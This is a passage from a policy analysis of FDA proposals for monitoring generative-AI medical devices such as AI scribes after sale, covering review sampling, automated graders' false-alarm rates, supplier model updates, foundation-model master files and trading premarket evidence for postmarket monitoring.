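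A good scheme would therefore involve both. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. In 2024, Dreyer suggested that the agency consider "deployer" responsibilities for local users. A large hospital could take these on, but a family practice with three doctors would struggle to read even 200 extra notes a month.

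Reviewers' standards can also change. Clinicians often disagree about whether a flagged error is genuine, so a new panel can make the error rate appear to rise or fall even if the device has not changed. Mixing some of last year's notes, unmarked, into each month's sample would show whether the reviewers have become stricter.

### The 2025 request and other proposals

A year earlier, in September 2025, FDA had requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices, including generative ones, in real use. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including performance metrics, data sources, monitoring tools, human-AI interaction, and the events that should trigger a reassessment. According to the trade magazine 24x7, FDA named changes in clinical practice, patients, data and user behaviour as causes of drift, and said that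 tests on fixed or past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave as these change.

FDA received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reports. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* gives the industry's examples of these rules, which include those for monitoring feedback, handling complaints and controlling faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called FDA's interest in drift timely, but it too preferred to rely on companies' existing quality systems.

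A company could fit a monthly review of sampled notes into its quality system, but people disagree about whether it should have to. A company that relied only on complaints would miss the fabrications that its users overlook. The American Hospital Association told FDA that bias, hallucinations and model drift show the need for measurement and evaluation after deployment, according to 24x7. It also wanted adverse event reports to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and real patients.

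FDA had already outlined how monitoring could become part of an authorisation. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes plans in which a maker sets out how it will collect data, detect and assess changes in performance, and deploy corrections. The maker would submit the plan before sale as one of the device's risk controls. For the scribe above, a plan could specify a sample of 2,000 notes a month and an alarm at 28 errors, and FDA could ask for a larger sample before agreeing.

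The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, would ask for less, relying on ordinary device safety processes where extra surveillance of AI would bring little benefit. Unpredictable devices with a medium or high risk of harm would undergo either periodic revalidation or performance monitoring. For revalidation, the maker could reuse its premarket test data to check that the latest outputs remain within acceptable limits. This resembles FDA's repeated benchmark and would also miss the laboratory's new unit.

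In Britain, the pilot of the MHRA's AI Airlock included the Federated AI Monitoring Service, a product from the company Newton's Tree that is meant to track how AI products perform once hospitals are using them. In a federated system, each hospital keeps its patient data and shares only results, which would let a monitor compare hospitals without collecting their records. An outside monitor also has less reason than the maker to overlook problems, but it still has to judge the content of the text. Software can detect that a hospital's scans come from a new machine without interpreting them, but finding an unsupported allergy in a note requires a person or another model to compare the note with the consultation.

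Some academic proposals draw on the way doctors are supervised. According to Innolitics, FDA cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026) and a 2025 paper by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Lenz notes that FDA modelled its approach on features of medical practice that include periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Public reporting would give hospitals useful new information, since a hospital choosing an AI scribe can rarely see how often it fabricates content. But the comparison with a licence is weak when something goes wrong, because a medical board can suspend one doctor while the rest of the clinic keeps working, whereas suspending a model stops it everywhere at once, including in clinics that no longer have another way to do the work. A regulator may therefore be slower to act.

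### Automated graders

A language model could read all 20,000 notes, and FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. According to Hall Render, FDA recognises that these agents would themselves need to be evaluated.

Suppose an automated grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the notes with a serious error, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it passes 95% of the notes without one. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, the share of alerts that are correct is

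(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

In 10,000 notes, the grader flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Most alerts are false because good notes are so much more common.

More than five in six alerts would be wrong. This is less of a problem if someone has the job of checking them, because reading all 585 flagged notes takes about 98 hours, while reading all 10,000 notes would take 1,667. It is more serious if the alerts go to the doctors who are signing the notes, because they would soon learn to dismiss them.

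A maker also cannot track serious errors just by counting alerts. If the rate of serious errors doubled to 2%, alerts would rise by about 15%, from 585 to 670. A fall in the grader's specificity from 95% to 94.1% would have the same effect, and a new layout for the notes might cause that fall. People have to read at least a sample of the flagged notes to tell whether the scribe is making more serious errors or the grader is wrongly flagging more notes.

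Evidence from clinical text suggests that real graders are hard to calibrate. The strict graders in the 2026 census of three scribes raised few false alerts but dismissed errors that clinicians considered genuine. Under a looser instruction, one of them flagged more than three times as many notes. On 2,000 notes a month, it would flag about 1,930 instead of about 560. A maker can choose either instruction, but if it changes the instruction between months, it can no longer compare those months' results.

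Automated graders are poor at noticing omissions, so for now a monitoring scheme that relies on them is mainly useful for looking for fabrications, and people still have to check for what the notes leave out.

A harder problem arises when the grader makes the same mistakes as the product. Suppose the model behind the dosing tool wrongly uses 50 kg as the weight limit for apixaban. If the same model also grades the output, it will apply the same limit and approve the wrong dose. The usual tests, which use errors planted by engineers, can miss this problem. A grader might catch 90% of the planted errors but only half of the device's own, because it misreads the same passages as the device. The maker would then expect it to miss ten of every 100 real errors, when it would actually miss 50. The maker can detect this by testing the grader on real errors that clinicians found independently.

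FDA wants adjudicators to be independent, which for a model would mean using one from another company. That should reduce shared errors, though developers train their models on much of the same text. Innolitics would use human audits and have a second leading model check the first. A second model offers no protection against misheard drug names, because they are already in the transcript that all the models read. The maker could have a different speech recogniser transcribe a sample of the recordings and look for drug names that differ between the two transcripts.

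### When the supplier changes the model

A device can suddenly get worse even if its maker has changed nothing. Arnold & Porter distinguishes between the maker's own updates, continuing changes to a model in use, and updates by the foundation model's supplier. FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to suppliers' updates, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples of ways to do this.

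The simplest control is version pinning, in which the supplier keeps providing the maker with a particular dated version of the model after releasing newer ones. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate this now and to require suppliers to notify them of changes. Pinning only delays a change of model, because suppliers eventually retire old versions and the maker then has to switch by the supplier's deadline. The supplier may also change the software around a pinned model. Hall Render points out that foundation models can influence when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. For example, a new safety filter that blocks discussion of overdoses could stop a therapy agent from responding when a patient mentions one.

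Notice helps only if it leaves time for testing. Clinicians would need about 500 hours to compare 3,000 new notes with their transcripts, so a week's warning is of little use to a small company. Hall Render also recommends that contracts cover audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. A large device company may be able to negotiate these provisions, but a start-up that buys access on standard terms probably cannot.

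A maker can also check whether a cloud supplier has changed its model without notice. In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect such a change. At a low temperature setting, the same model should write nearly the same text each night, so a sudden difference across many cases suggests a new version. This can reveal a change much sooner than a monthly review, but a difference in wording does not show whether the notes have become better or worse.

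To see which errors the update introduced or removed, the maker could run both versions on the same recordings, if it still has access to the old version. Clinicians would then read only the pairs of outputs that differ on a drug, dose, allergy, diagnosis or examination finding. This saves most of the reading but misses errors that both versions make.

It is unsettled what FDA would require next. Arnold & Porter describe a range from the maker recording a device change in its quality system to FDA authorising the change beforehand. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) falls between these two. But Hall Render notes that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify in advance. UpDoc's plan, for example, does not cover a change of language model, and a maker cannot describe a model that its supplier has not yet built.

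A plan could describe the test instead. The maker would promise that any new version will pass the same benchmark as the original before patients encounter it. This fits FDA's idea of using the premarket assessment as a baseline, but the test has to be as large as the original. Passing 300 cases instead of 3,000 could not rule out an error rate ten times higher. After a few such updates, the evidence FDA used to authorise the device would no longer describe the product in use.

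Lenz also points out that FDA's quality rules call for new verification after release when a device's design changes, but performance can drift without a design change. When the laboratory changed its unit, the dosing tool stayed the same, so those rules would not have prompted its maker to retest it. Lenz thinks that PCCPs could help and that the quality rules may need updating too.

### Master files for foundation models

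Device makers often cannot answer a regulator's questions about a model that another company built. FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its performance across patient groups, and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates.

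MedTech Dive reports that a lawyer, Bondoc, compared a language model inside a device to the gel capsules used in medicines. FDA needs to know what a capsule is made of when it assesses a drug that uses one, and the master file would give it similar information about the model. But a language model may be replaced several times a year and the device maker cannot inspect it, whereas a capsule's composition stays the same unless its maker changes the recipe, and many drug makers can test the capsules they receive. The master file would need a new entry for every version of the model, and even a complete file would not show how a particular scribe or chatbot performs. FDA would not be authorising the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

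FDA acknowledges, in a question that Innolitics quotes, that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Health care may be a small part of their business, and a detailed account of their training data is valuable to competitors. They can also sell access to device makers without filing anything. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer stand out among suppliers. This might work if a file made device makers' own applications noticeably easier, because they would then consider whether one exists when choosing a model. Otherwise, developers with little to hide may be the most willing to file, and FDA would learn less about the models it is most worried about.

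Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about how their devices evolve. Device regulation usually works this way, but the maker of a generative AI device may be waiting for the same information from its supplier.

### Less evidence before sale, more after it

FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after the device is sold. Its decision could determine how much evidence there is when the first patients use these devices.

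In 2024, Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, proposed to FDA's advisers that companies trade premarket testing for monitoring after sale. It argues that this would save companies money and give FDA more evidence. A premarket study measures one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch, and the company pays for it before earning anything, which can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers the versions and patients that follow, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The argument has some merit, since comparing an AI scribe with doctors could require 25,000 notes from each, and a popular scribe writes that many in a few weeks.

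The extra notes become evidence only when someone checks them. Suppose a maker tests 300 notes instead of 3,000 and finds no serious error, although 0.8% of notes contain one. The chance of this result is about 9%, and with 3,000 notes it would be practically zero. If hospitals then produce 20,000 notes a month, 160 of them will contain a serious error, compared with 20 if the rate were 1 in 1,000. A monthly review of 200 notes that raises an alarm at two serious errors would take about two months on average to detect the problem. By then, the scribe will have drafted about 340 notes with serious errors, of which clinicians would correct an unknown share before signing.

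Starting sales slowly gives a much better result. The maker could limit the first month to 2,000 notes and have independent clinicians read them all. About 16 would contain serious errors, more than enough to show that the rate was far above 1 in 1,000. The reading would take 333 hours, compared with 500 for a premarket test of 3,000 notes, and reviewers could send corrections to the hospitals within days. FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets a few makers supply devices to patients before authorisation while they collect data, though it does not require this kind of review.

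Relying on monitoring after sale exposes patients to errors that have not yet been found. An allergy that the device invents does no harm to an actor playing a patient in a premarket test, but it may stay in a real patient's record for years. Most patients would not know that they were part of the evidence. This approach is therefore easier to defend for a tool whose mistakes a clinician can correct than for one that advises people with chest pain at home, where a single wrong answer could be fatal before anyone reviews it. It also makes little sense for errors that premarket testing could easily have found, such as a dosing tool's failure to convert units.

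The trade has a precedent in FDA's existing guidance on weighing benefits and risks, which Lenz points out already allows postmarket data to resolve some remaining questions about effectiveness. But in Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to use that option, which is discouraging for companies. One likely reason is that a regulator finds it harder to withdraw a product that doctors rely on than to delay one they have never used.

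FDA may also lack the powers it would need, as Lenz warns, though this may depend on the device's route to market. RAPS reports that an official at the 2024 meeting explained that a De Novo authorisation creates a new device type with its own special controls, and asked the committee what a good monitoring plan would contain. FDA could perhaps write such a plan into those controls. It is less likely that FDA could also make a foundation model's developer take part, because the developer does not sell a device.

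Commenters on the discussion paper want different things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants postmarket controls to suit a device's intended use and be proportional to its risk. The AMA also supports risk-based oversight. Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, which would presumably leave developers to pay for the monitoring. In the 2025 round, patients had asked for stronger reporting.

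Device companies asked FDA not to add new requirements after sale. Of the answers in that round, theirs is the hardest to reconcile with trading lighter premarket demands for closer monitoring later. If the agency relaxed its premarket demands and also accepted that request, companies would have less to prove at both stages. FDA could prevent this by deciding, before it authorises a device, how many outputs independent clinicians will read each month, how many serious errors will trigger an investigation, and how many will stop sales until the maker has fixed the problem.
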